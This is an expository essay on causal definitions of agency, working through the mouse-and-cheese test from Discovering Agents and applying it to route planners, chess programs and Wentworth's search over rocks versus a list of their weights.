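# Causal definitions of agency applied to planners and search procedures

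## What the causal definition says and why internal search is a hard case

Causal definitions of agency classify a system by what it would do if its actions had different effects. AI safety researchers use them to find out which parts of a machine learning system pursue a goal. The underlying idea is older and owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that agents act for reasons.

A route planner is a hard case for a causal definition of agency. Deleting a bridge from its map changes the route it returns. Its answer depends on where the roads lead, which looks like the mark of an agent. But the program reads a map, not the roads themselves. It is therefore unclear whether the planner counts as an agent and, if it does, whether it is one in relation to the map or to the roads. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, calls GPS navigation systems "somewhat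 goal-directed", which doesn't settle either question.

### The firm and the rock

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would adopt a different policy in a world where its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that gives an output for every situation the system may meet.

Two examples motivate the proposal by contrasting something that suits an outcome because of that outcome with something that suits it by chance. In the first, a firm sets the price of its product to maximise profit. If its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm learned of this, it would probably charge a different price. In the second, a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and it cuts the flow of water as well as a plug designed for the job. If the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size.

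The rock is a problem for any definition based only on what a system actually does. An earlier proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues counts a system as an agent when an objective allows a much shorter description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that a rock of the perfect size might qualify, since its behaviour fits the objective of blocking the pipe. They add that the proposal fails in very simple settings, because the behaviour of a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice already has a description so short that no objective could shorten it further. Asking what the system would do under other conditions avoids both difficulties, because even a one-bit policy may change with the conditions, while the rock's behaviour never will. But this requires someone to change how the world works, or reason carefully about what would happen if they did, rather than only watch the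 system.

The condition that the firm learns of the change matters a great deal. An experimenter can simply tell a person about a change. With an animal or a learning program, the experimenter can apply the change in every trial and wait until the behaviour settles. A system that has no way to learn of the change cannot adapt to it, however sophisticated its internal workings. Kenton and colleagues apply this reasoning to thermostats. If a heater is rewired so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so by their account the thermostat is not an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the heater. They reach the same verdict on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process is an agent,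 but the policy it produces generally is not, because the policy no longer changes after training.

In a comment under Zachary Kenton's forum post *Discovering agents* (2022), which shares the paper's title, one of the paper's authors suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that adapt by themselves, without inheriting their agency from evolution, a designer or a training run. Humans qualify, since they can adjust to a new environment without evolving again. A planner that recomputes its route seems to have at least some of this ability, since nobody has to redesign it when the map changes.

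### What "would adapt" means

Claims about what would happen need a model to support them, usually a structural causal model. This is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others and background conditions. *Causality: a brief introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, uses a garden as an example. The chance of rain is 30%. The sprinkler runs exactly when it does not rain. The grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler runs, and not otherwise.

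Now suppose the sprinkler is off. How likely is green grass? That depends on how the sprinkler came to be off.

- An observer looks out of the window and sees it off. The sprinkler stops only for rain, so it must be raining, and the grass will certainly be green.
- Someone walks over and turns it off. This tells them nothing about the weather, so the chance of green grass is the chance of rain, 30%.
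- The sprinkler was on today and the grass is green, and someone wonders whether the grass would have been green with the sprinkler off. Since the sprinkler ran, it did not rain. Without rain and without the sprinkler the grass would not have been green, so the probability is zero.

Hammond and colleagues derive the last of these answers, and the other two follow from the same rules. Turning the sprinkler off by hand is an *intervention*, which replaces the sprinkler's equation with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. The question about today is a *counterfactual*, which keeps the background conditions of the actual case and changes one thing. Interventions also define the direction of causation, since turning on the sprinkler changes the grass but painting the grass green doesn't affect the sprinkler.

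A change can test whether a system is an agent only if the system has a chance to adapt to it. In Hammond and colleagues' garden example, Mr Jones controls the tap. Suppose a gardener replaces the lawn with a variety that needs less water. If Mr Jones learns of this before he settles on a watering routine, he can choose a different one. If the gardener replaces the lawn afterwards without telling him, Mr Jones keeps to his routine, which doesn't show whether he is an agent.

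The definition concerns changes in a system's rule, which are different from changes in its output. An automatic sprinkler with a rain sensor varies its output from day to day in response to the rain, but its rule, "run when dry", stays the same. It would keep watering a lawn of plastic grass, whereas Mr Jones would stop. To represent changes in the rule, the formal version gives each rule its own variable, called a *mechanism variable*, so that an experimenter can ask what the rule responds to.

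The definition is already hard to apply to the route planner, because the same computation can be described in two ways. If the map is an input, as rain is to the sprinkler, the planner always applies the same rule for turning maps into routes. If the map is part of the planner, the planner's rule for turning destinations into routes changes whenever the map does.

### Optimisers, selection and control

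Unlike the sprinkler, the planner has an internal optimiser, a procedure that compares candidate outputs or plans by a score and returns one that scores well. Much of the discussion of such procedures goes back to Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on some objective, and if it explicitly represents that objective. Planning algorithms qualify, as do the algorithms that train neural networks, which search through possible settings of the network's weights. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in the bottle, but it does not qualify because its designer did the searching.

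In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger called this definition "very mechanistic" and contrasted it with others, such as Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system is an agent if it helps to think of its behaviour as aimed at an objective. The label fits because, for Hubinger and colleagues, whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs and not on its inputs and outputs. Kenton and colleagues instead consider how the system would behave if things were different, whatever runs inside it. The bottle cap and the rock meet neither definition, so these easy cases do not show how much the two definitions differ.

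In *Selection vs Control*, an essay responding to the work on learned optimization, Abram Demski distinguishes two things that the word "optimizer" covers. Simulated annealing, a standard method for finding good solutions to a mathematical problem, is an example of *selection*. It constructs a candidate, scores it, tries another, and after many rounds outputs a single choice. Discarding a candidate wastes nothing but computing time, because only the final choice matters. A heat-seeking missile is an example of *control*. It has sensors and fins, it flies one path, and every correction affects where it can go next. It cannot observe how the other paths would have turned out.

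Being able to try options without consequences matters more than the number of options. A gambler in front of a row of slot machines can try any of them at any time, much as a search can, but Demski counts the gambler's problem as control because every pull wins or loses real money. The gambler can also adapt without searching. Someone who stays with a machine after a win and moves on after a loss will drift towards the better machines, and will drift elsewhere if the casino changes the odds, without comparing the machines by a score.

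The strongest controllers, however, usually do contain a search, which Demski describes as the best known way of building very powerful controllers. His example is a chess program. It is a controller because it plays each game once and every move counts, but it chooses each move by evaluating a great many options, which is selection. The program does well as a selector if it picks options that score high in its model of the game or the environment, and as a controller if it achieves its goal in the real environment. Demski likens the difference to that between map and territory, and notes that the search "can only do as well as its model can tell it". He does not formally define either term, and by the end of the essay he is inclined to think that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

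A comment under Demski's essay, by someone who co-wrote the work on learned optimization, could support an argument that a search makes a system an agent in the causal sense. A selector given a very unfamiliar input will still return something that scores well on its objective, because that is how selectors work, whereas a controller without a search is more likely to stop working altogether. If the unfamiliar input describes a world in which actions have different effects, the selector will choose differently and choose well, which is close to what Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. The commenter had fairly low confidence in the argument, and Hubinger and colleagues left open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. Another commenter identified the argument's weak point, which is that every search takes place within some model of the world,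 and if the model does not match the world, the search may optimise nothing outside the system.

### Two meanings of "consequences"

Suppose the organisers of a chess tournament announce that stalemate, normally a draw, now counts as a win for the player who forces it. A human player who hears the announcement starts to steer towards stalemate. A chess program whose rules nobody has edited still scores stalemate as a draw. It searches as hard as before and plays the same way, even though its moves now have different consequences. If a programmer instead edits the program's rules to count stalemate as a win, while the tournament keeps the old rules, the program starts aiming for stalemate at once, even though the consequences of its moves have not changed.

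The program always adapts to "consequences" in the sense of what its model predicts, but it adapts to what actually happens at the board only when someone or something updates the file. Kenton and colleagues write of influence on "the world" and require that the system can learn of the change, so the two meanings coincide in their examples. A firm that hears about its customers has, in effect, had its model updated. A program that searches over a stored model can receive no update, or a false one.

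In a comment on *Discovering agents*, Roman Leventov argued that many of the rules to which an agent supposedly responds are best understood as beliefs. The paper's running example is a mouse looking for cheese, and he would place the rules of the mouse's world in its brain. On this reading the chess program passes the test easily, but so would a planner whose map showed a city that never existed. The test would then no longer show whether a system steers anything outside itself, which is a serious drawback if we look for agents because we are concerned about what they may do.

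Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include only variables that they know how to measure and set. The practical way to change a mouse's belief is to change its cage and wait for the mouse to find out. A planner's map and the road it represents can be changed separately, since an engineer can edit the map and a road crew can close the road. A modeller can therefore run the test for agency once on the planner's model and once on the world, and the results may differ.

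The formal version of the definition also includes a check that a system passes only if it stops adapting once it can learn that its output no longer has effects. A manager who knows that the shop has closed for good, for example, has no reason to keep adjusting its prices to the market. But a route planner left running on a server, with no driver reading its routes, will usually recompute them whenever the map changes.

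Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a recommender system and to a pair of learning programs, but not to route planners or game programs, so whether those are agents has to be worked out from the definition. The answer depends on three causal links. The first runs to the search from what it reads, which may be a map that an engineer typed in, a model that a network learned, or the objects themselves. The second runs from the world to the model. A frozen model receives nothing after it is built, while a refreshed one may be updated with a road closure within minutes, or only at the next round of training. The third runs from the output back to the world, and it holds only as long as a driver takes the suggested turning or a machine carries out the chosen move.

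## A mouse on ice: how the formal test works

Kenton and colleagues introduce their test with a mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse scores 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

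A mouse that goes right can get the cheese in two ways. It may keep its footing and find the cheese on the right, with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or it may slip to the left and find the cheese there, with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. The total is 0.70. Going left gives 0.30, so the mouse should go right. If someone lowers q to 0.1, the two totals swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left.

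The mouse's best choice depends on the ice as much as on the cheese. At p = 0.25 the mouse usually lands on the side it did not choose, so it should aim left to end up on the right. In general, the chance of getting cheese after choosing right minus the chance after choosing left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). This difference is positive when p and q are both above or both below one half, negative when one is above and the other below, and zero when either is one half.

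| p (lands where it chose) | q (cheese on the right) | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

### Variables and their mechanisms

The example has three object-level variables, which take a value in each run: the mouse's choice D, its position X, and whether it gets the cheese, U. The choice affects the position, which affects the outcome, so the causal graph is D → X → U. A wind-up toy that always rolls to the right would have the same graph. Unlike the toy, the mouse changes its rule when p or q changes, but a graph of single runs cannot show this.

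Kenton and colleagues therefore give every object-level variable a mechanism variable, which fixes how it depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the floor, p; that of U is the distribution of the cheese, q; and that of D is the mouse's decision rule. They adapted this construction from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), which uses it to show how players' strategies depend on one another and on the odds of the game.

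An experimenter can intervene on either layer. Picking up the mouse in one trial and putting it down on the left is an object-level intervention. The mouse has already settled on its rule and cannot adjust it in response. Salting the floor before every trial is a mechanism intervention, which the mouse can learn about and adjust its rule to suit. The mouse learns only from earlier trials, so the experimenter has to wait for its behaviour to settle and then watch many more trials to find out its new rule. Strictly, this would take infinitely many trials.

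An arrow from the cheese distribution to the decision rule runs against the direction of D → X → U, but it can arise through repeated trials. An appendix to the paper works through the example of a program that repeatedly pulls slot-machine arms. The odds affect the first reward, which affects the policy in the second round. If the modeller leaves the first round's choice and reward out of the diagram and merges what remains of the two rounds, the result is a direct arrow from the odds to the policy. Earlier trials link the cheese distribution to the mouse's rule in the same way.

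In the comments under Kenton and colleagues' forum post, Ryan Carey, who works on causal models of this kind, objected that someone must decide what counts as a policy before the test can begin. He wrote that the formalism works well once the variables are divided neatly into two layers, but a physical system doesn't come with such a division. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the method relies on one, but replied that the slot-machine derivation supplies it naturally whenever a situation repeats, because the modeller then needs to name only the object-level variables. This answer works well for mice and learning programs, but less well for a program that faces each problem only once.

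### Finding the arrows

Kenton and colleagues use a procedure they call leave-one-out causal discovery to find which variables affect which. It treats all six variables, including the mechanisms, in the same way.

1. Choose a possible cause and a possible effect.
2. Hold all the other variables fixed by intervening on them.
3. Set the possible cause to one value and then to another, and compare the behaviour of the possible effect.
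4. If the behaviour differs, draw an arrow from the cause to the effect. If not, try other values and other settings of the fixed variables, and leave the arrow out only if none of them makes a difference.
5. Repeat this for every ordered pair of variables.

Holding the other variables fixed removes indirect effects. The mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese only through its position. Once the experimenter has fixed the position, changing the choice doesn't change whether the mouse gets the cheese, so there is no arrow from D to U.

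Both of the other mechanisms have arrows to the decision rule. With p held at 0.75, changing q from 0.9 to 0.1 switches the rule from right to left. With q held at 0.9, changing p from 0.75 to 0.25 does the same. The table also shows that one setting of the fixed variables is not enough, because an experimenter who held p at 0.5 would see no response to the cheese.

The procedure takes a lot of computation. In the forum comments, Zachary Kenton guessed that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, though he had not considered it in detail. The number of pairs of variables grows at that rate, but the number of settings to try for each pair can grow much faster, doubling with every extra yes-or-no variable.

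### Terminal edges

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because of the cheese. To capture this difference, Kenton and colleagues label some of the arrows between mechanisms as *terminal*. An arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when W no longer affects anything further along.
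- V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism when V no longer affects anything further along.

Loosely, V's rule responds to W for its own sake, and only while V can have effects. The experimenter makes these cuts by changing the mechanisms of the variables directly downstream so that they ignore what comes before them. As with any mechanism intervention, the system has to be able to learn of the cut. The first condition holds if the response survives at least one way of making the cut. The second, the disconnection test, holds only if the response disappears under every way of making it.

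The arrow from the cheese distribution to the decision rule meets the first condition because nothing lies downstream of getting the cheese, so there is nothing to cut. For the disconnection test, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The floor might become so slippery that the mouse lands on either side with equal probability (p = 0.5), or a tilting floor might always tip it to the left. The mouse then has the same chance of getting cheese whichever way it sets off. Moving the cheese may still change how often the mouse eats, but it gives the mouse no reason to prefer one direction, so an informed mouse ignores the cheese when choosing. The arrow is therefore terminal.

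The arrow from the slipperiness of the floor fails the first condition. The mouse's position determines whether it gets the cheese. Suppose the experimenter cuts this link by handing out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops responding to changes in p, because it has no reason to care where it lands or how slippery the floor is.

Leave-one-out discovery and the labelling of terminal edges together make up Algorithm 1 of the paper. Algorithm 2 turns the labelled graph into a diagram of a game:

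- A variable is a *decision* if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism.
- A variable is a *utility*, something that an agent pursues for its own sake, if a terminal edge leads out of its mechanism.
- All other variables are *chance* variables.
- Decisions and utilities that terminal edges link together belong to the same agent.

In the mouse example, Algorithm 2 labels the choice a decision, the cheese a utility and the position a chance variable. If no mechanism responds to any other, the algorithm finds no decisions and therefore no agents.

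The tutorial slides *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) give a shorter recipe without terminal edges. A decision is roughly a variable whose mechanism has an incoming link, and a utility is roughly one whose mechanism has an outgoing link. This is easier to remember, but taken literally, it would also make the mouse's position a utility, because the rule responds to the ice. It also omits the disconnection test, so it would count any rule that responds to another mechanism as a decision, even if the response served no purpose.

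### What the theorem assumes

Suppose a system really is a game, with its own decisions, utilities and agents. Theorem 1 of the paper guarantees that Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 recovers the diagram of that game exactly if five assumptions hold. In plain words, the assumptions are as follows.

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from those of other agents, with at least one decision and one utility.
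2. Every agent plays a best response. Whatever mechanisms the experimenter changes, it adopts a rule that maximises its expected utility in every situation it may face.
3. If several rules are equally good, the agent chooses between them by a fixed order of preference.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way, or set it to any value if it has no causes.

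The mouse example illustrates the proof. Assumption 5 lets the experimenter remove the ice and always put the cheese on the right, so going right is certain to succeed. By assumption 2, the mouse goes right. The experimenter then moves the cheese permanently to the left, and the mouse goes left. This establishes the arrow from the cheese distribution to the rule. If the experimenter then makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, both directions are equally good, and by assumption 3 the mouse does not switch without a reason. The arrow is therefore terminal, and the algorithm correctly identifies the decision.

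The proof must also show that nothing else is labelled a decision, and for this it relies on assumption 4. We cannot make that assumption in a disputed case such as a route planner, because the dispute is about whether the planner's rule is a decision. An experimenter can still run the test on a planner, but the result then applies a definition of agency, and the theorem does not independently confirm it.

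Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which Algorithm 2 finds every decision but may produce false positives. The model must include the utility or a variable on the causal path to it, and the included variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must be able to intervene in a way that changes which policy is best, and the agent must be able to respond to that intervention.

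They regard assumption 1 as the most restrictive of the five. For example, it fails when a robot helps a human and both have the same utility, and Algorithm 2 then merges them into one agent. It also fails when an agent's choice can affect its own payoff only by changing another agent's behaviour, and Algorithm 2 then misses the first agent. A search procedure that works alone towards one score raises neither problem, but it does raise difficulties with best responses, ties and awareness.

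A search rarely plays a best response, because it rarely examines every option. A chess program that looks only a few moves ahead may miss the best move. After a small change in the rules, it might play the same mediocre move as before, and an experimenter would see no response. The framework can accommodate weaker players, because Hammond and colleagues describe each agent by a *rationality relation*, which lists the rules it might adopt for each setting of the other mechanisms. Best response is one such relation, and they mention that one could equally define agents that act at random or minimise their own utility.

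Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that every variable plays a best response if its utility function gives all outcomes the same value. Testing for best response therefore shows little unless the utility is also constrained. Without a constraint, the rock that happens to fit a pipe counts as an agent without preferences. The paper calls an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The rock does not qualify, because its size never changes. A chess program with a short horizon probably does, since a large enough change in its rules will affect its play even if a small one doesn't.

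Ties are common in search. Two routes may be equally long, and a program that returns the first one it finds may return the other after someone reorders the list of roads. An experimenter who reordered the list while changing something else could mistake the new choice for adaptation. The problem is worst in the disconnection test, because the cut makes every option equally good for an agent that knows about it. In software, the experimenter can easily prevent this by keeping the order of the data and any random numbers the same in all runs.

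Assumption 2 implicitly requires awareness, since an agent cannot play a best response to a change it doesn't know about. Hammond and colleagues assume that all agents know the parameters of the game, and set aside the more complicated case where they don't. In the mouse example, this means the mouse knows p and q. A search procedure has only the information in its model, which may be wrong.

A change may also be visible to only part of a system. According to *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024), earlier work on causal games assumed that either all agents or none saw an intervention before choosing their policies. The paper extends the theory so that each agent can respond to whichever interventions it sees. This is closer to the situation of a driver with a route planner, where either one may have information about a closed road that the other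 lacks.

### Thermostats, frozen policies and the processes that made them

The need for awareness explains why, according to the paper, thermostats and trained policies pass the test only together with the process that made them. Suppose engineers train a robot mouse with the cheese usually on the right, at q = 0.9, and then freeze its policy, which is to go right. If someone later changes q to 0.1, the robot keeps going right and finds the cheese in 30% of trials, although going left would find it in 70%. No arrow leads from the cheese distribution to the policy, so the policy is not a decision.

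Now suppose the engineers move the cheese before training begins. The robot learns to go left. If we count training as part of the system, the policy responds to the cheese, and the missing arrow appears. Like an object-level intervention, a change made after the policy is frozen has no effect on the policy.

Training should also pass the disconnection test. Engineers who knew that the robot's wheels would never touch the floor would have no reason to train it to favor either side. A training algorithm without that information would receive rewards that didn't depend on the robot's actions, so it couldn't learn from them which way the robot should go. Random fluctuations might still make the robot tend to go one way, which would break assumption 3.

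Kenton and colleagues concede that having to consider a system's creation may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. Including the creation process also means that a great many things are agents together with their makers. A plug made to fit a pipe would have been larger if the pipe had been wider, so the plug and the plumber who made it pass the test together. The rock does not pass, because nobody shaped it for the pipe. The test can therefore tell designed objects from ones that fit by chance, but not a plug from a person.

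### Proper agents

Carey asked in his comment whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant fights because it represents a desire to save its queen. Everitt answered that humans would have evolved a different reflex in a different world. He therefore attributed the agency behind the reflex to evolution, much as he attributed a thermostat's to its designers. He gave the same answer for the ant.

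Carey had also asked how accurate the ant's beliefs about the coming battle would have to be. In response, Everitt suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that adapt by themselves and do not merely inherit their agency. He thought the ant would probably not quite qualify. He called his thoughts on this half-developed, and the paper does not formally define the term.

To make the idea more precise, MacDermott and colleagues suggest using mechanism interventions on different timescales to measure how quickly a system adapts. They also borrow Dennett's classification of agents by how they adapt. Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning and Gregorian agents by learning from others. In their example, a species may adapt to cold by growing warmer fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat.

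The mouse can illustrate the first three of these. Mice born to go right will adapt to a change in the cheese only over generations, as those that go left eat better and have more young. A mouse that learns from experience will adapt over several trials. A third mouse might read p and q from a card beside the starting square, work out its chance of cheese in each direction, and take the better one. If new values on the card make the other direction better, this mouse will switch on its next trial, without having to evolve, retrain or fail first.

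A procedure that replans at run time works like the third mouse, so it is a natural candidate for a proper agent. It adapts by itself while running the same program. It can even respond to disconnection, as long as its model includes the effect of its own output, as a card showing p = 0.5 would.

But the third mouse responds to the card, much as the chess program responds to its stored rules. If someone moves the cheese and leaves the card alone, the mouse keeps going the wrong way. It adapts to the cheese's real position only if the card changes to match. If a person has to rewrite the card, part of the adaptation again comes from outside the mouse.

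## A pile of rocks: the same search on objects and on a list of weights

The mouse that reads a card relies on a record, while the mouse that learns from experience relies on the cheese itself. The two mice also use different procedures to reach an answer. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example that uses the same search procedure twice, first on a pile of rocks and then on a list of their weights.

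The task is to find the heaviest rock that is no heavier than a reference weight. If the rocks weigh 3, 5, 8 and 9 kg and the reference weighs 8.5 kg, the answer is the 8 kg rock.

### Search on the territory and search on a map

The first version needs only a balance with two pans. Someone compares each rock with the reference and discards it if it is heavier. Otherwise, they compare it with the best rock so far and keep the heavier of the two. If the rocks come in the order 5, 8, 3, 9, they keep the 5 kg rock, replace it with the 8 kg rock, discard the 3 kg rock because it is lighter than the 8 kg rock, and discard the 9 kg rock because it is heavier than the reference. This takes six comparisons and leaves the 8 kg rock, without anyone finding out what any rock weighs in kilograms.

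In the second version, someone weighs the reference and all the rocks on a scale that gives readings, then enters the weights in a spreadsheet. A program goes down the column making the same two comparisons and also picks the 8 kg rock. Someone still has to find that rock in the pile, which may be difficult if nobody labelled the rocks.

Wentworth calls the first version search on the territory and the second search on a map. He counts Google Maps' route-finding and a person making a plan as search on a map, and a thermostat and a heat-seeking missile as search on the territory. In practice the two kinds tend to use different algorithms, but he stresses that they don't have to. So a definition based only on the algorithm, like Hubinger and colleagues', seemingly must treat the two versions alike.

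Wentworth thinks this distinction is usually more useful than the one *Selection vs Control* draws between selection and control. The two distinctions are different, because the balance search is selection but takes place on the territory. It counts as selection because it tries candidates and discards them, losing only time.

### What a list is good for

A list of weights takes work to make, but people can start it before they know what they will use it for. They can weigh the rocks before the reference weight arrives. Later, they can use the same list to answer other questions, such as which rock is lightest or which rocks add up to 20 kg. Wentworth compares the list to a capital investment. For a single journey, measuring a few paths directly might be quicker than drawing a street map, but thousands of people can use the map once it exists.

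A list can also be arranged for fast searching. With a thousand rocks, the balance search needs at least a thousand comparisons for every new reference weight. One reader of Wentworth's essay pointed out that someone with only a balance could sort the rocks by weight first. This takes roughly ten thousand comparisons, but finding the place of a new reference in the sorted order then takes only about ten. After about ten searches, sorting first requires fewer comparisons in total.

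Searching on the territory has the advantage of relying on fewer assumptions. It only requires the balance to work correctly. Searching on the list depends on the scale staying calibrated and giving precise enough readings, on nobody corrupting the spreadsheet, and on someone matching the chosen entry to the right rock. A scale that rounds to the nearest kilogram might record the 8.5 kg reference as 9 kg, and the program would then choose the 9 kg rock, which would have failed the comparison on the balance. Another reader added that the makers of a list have to guess what people will need to know, since a list of weights doesn't help someone who wants the most beautiful rock.

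### Chipping a rock

Neither Wentworth nor Kenton and colleagues apply the causal test to the rocks. The results below come from applying the definition to Wentworth's example, with the weights given above.

Suppose someone chips the 8 kg rock down to 4 kg after the weighing but before either search begins. The balance search now keeps the 5 kg rock, the heaviest the reference allows. The chipped rock is still listed at 8 kg, so the program chooses it, and whoever fetches it comes back with a 4 kg rock.

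The outcome depends on when the 8 kg rock chips. If it chips before the weighing, both searches find the 5 kg rock. If it chips during the balance search, just after outweighing the 5 kg rock, the balance search makes the same mistake as the list search, because it has already discarded the 5 kg rock and the chipped rock still outweighs the 3 kg rock.

| When the 8 kg rock becomes a 4 kg rock | Balance search picks | List search picks |
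|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 kg rock | 8 kg rock |
| Before the weighing | 5 kg rock | 5 kg rock |
| After the weighing, before the search | 5 kg rock | chipped rock (4 kg) |
| After the 5 kg rock has lost to it | chipped rock (4 kg) | chipped rock (4 kg) |
| Before every run, with a new weighing each time | 5 kg rock | 5 kg rock |

The last row is a mechanism intervention, the kind of change the definition relies on, and both searches adapt to it. They differ in how they respond to an object-level intervention made between the weighing and the search.

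We can represent the rock's weight by two variables, its weight at the weighing and its weight during the search. The list search depends on the first and the balance search on the second. A lasting change in weight affects both variables, so the choice changes in either version. Chipping the rock between the weighing and the search affects only the second variable. Leave-one-out discovery would therefore draw different arrows between the object-level variables of the two versions. But Kenton and colleagues identify decisions by the arrows between mechanisms, which are the same in both versions.

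Chipping the rock after the weighing in every run would also distinguish the two versions, and it would be a lasting change. But it would not be a fair test, because the list search could not detect the change unless someone reported the actual weights of the fetched rocks.

### Is either version an agent?

As with the route planner's map, whether the search is an agent depends on how we describe the weights, and the answer is the same for both versions. If the weights are inputs, both versions would keep taking the heaviest permitted rock even if the customer began to want light ones, so neither is an agent by itself. If the weights are part of the mechanism that determines what the customer gets from each choice, both versions adapt when the weights change.

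Even on the second description, both fail the disconnection test. Suppose the customer ignores the chosen rock and takes one from the pile at random. A person working the balance would probably stop once they found out. A machine would keep selecting rocks, and so would the program with the spreadsheet.

The two versions match only because every run includes a new weighing. Suppose someone weighs the rocks once, in January, and uses the list all year. If the 8 kg rock loses half its weight in February, the list will still show 8 kg in December. The list is a frozen model, and only the balance search adapts to the change.

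The result therefore depends on what counts as a run. The February chip is a lasting change if each search is a run, but a change partway through a run if the whole year is one run. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the related objection that Kenton and colleagues' method does not define what makes a variable a mechanism. A modeller can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. The paper avoids the problem by defining goal-directedness in ordinary causal models, which have no separate layer of mechanisms.

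### Is the distinction real?

Some readers of Wentworth's essay doubted that the two kinds of search really differ. One argued that a map is itself part of the territory. On this view, a spreadsheet is as physical as a rock, so the only difference is where the information is stored.

The spreadsheet is physical, and an experimenter can intervene on it just as on a rock. If someone changes the 8 kg rock's entry from 8 to 4 and leaves the rock alone, the list search picks the 5 kg rock while the balance search still picks the 8 kg rock. Where the information is stored matters because the entry and the rock can change independently.

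Another reader thought the two versions differed only in degree, since both pass information from one form to another and the list version does so more often. The timing result is the best support for this view. In both searches, each rock has a last moment when changing it can still affect the choice. That moment is the weighing in the list search and the rock's last time on a pan in the balance search, which is later but may still be well before the search ends.

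The method with the sorted rocks lies in between. Suppose someone has recorded the order of the four rocks, and the third is then chipped from 8 kg down to 4 kg. To place the 8.5 kg reference, they compare it with the second rock, then the third, then the fourth. It is heavier than the second and third and lighter than the fourth, so they choose the third, which is the same mistake the list search makes. They have just had the chipped rock on the balance, but they compared it only with the reference. If someone had instead cemented 2 kg of stone onto the third rock, it would have been heavier than the reference, and they would correctly have chosen the second rock, which weighs 5 kg. The list search would have chosen the third rock, which would then weigh 10 kg.

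Other readers observed that real searches often combine the two or alternate between them. One gave the example of a missile that follows GPS to the area of its target and then uses its sensors. *What does optimization mean, again*, an essay on how optimisation goes wrong, uses rocket design as an example. In theory, engineers could build and test every design. In practice they use a proxy model, and a search may then settle on a design that looks good only because the model is wrong. Testing real rockets does not remove the danger entirely, because a search that cuts weight to save money may produce a rocket that does well in tests but fails in conditions that nobody tried.

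Someone with the list of rocks could alternate too, by reweighing the chosen rock, correcting its entry and searching again. This would catch the chipped rock with one extra weighing. But it would miss a 9 kg rock that had shrunk to 8.4 kg, because the program would reject its old entry and nobody would reweigh it. Alternating therefore makes the list search respond to more changes in the rocks, but not to every change that would affect the balance search.

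### Does all optimisation happen in a model?

A stronger objection is that search on the territory does not exist. *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world*, an essay about advanced AI systems that plan, argues that such a system searches its model of the world and affects the world only as far as the model matches it. A deep search may find a solution that works only in the model, and a more powerful search makes this more likely. In the essay's example, strong chess programs playing each other sometimes both estimate that they have a small advantage. Each steers towards positions that it rates highly, so the game tends to reach positions on which their ratings disagree.

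This describes the list search well. If someone enters a 2 kg rock as 8.4 kg by mistake, the program will choose it over every correctly entered rock in the pile. The more entries the program searches, the more likely it is to come across an error like this. The essay adds that a system may have information that its model is wrong and still use the model to plan. For example, the spreadsheet might include a note that the third rock has been chipped, but a program that reads only the weights would choose the rock anyway.

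The balance search is a counterexample to the general claim. It finds the heaviest permitted rock without using a number for any rock's weight. If someone chips the 8 kg rock before the search, the search finds the 5 kg rock without anyone updating a model.

A machine could weigh the rocks and drop the losing one down a chute without predicting anything about any rock. This answers a defender who might say that the model is in the head of the person working the balance. One reader of Wentworth's essay took that view of someone looking for an ice cream stand in a park. On this reader's account, the person combines what they see, what they remember and the map on their phone into a prediction of where to walk, so all the searching happens on a map in the brain.

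The defender could also point out that keeping the best rock so far stores information. The rock's position records that it beat the earlier rocks, and this record can go out of date if someone chips the rock during the search. That is fair, but the record covers only past comparisons. Each new comparison depends on what the two rocks weigh at that moment.

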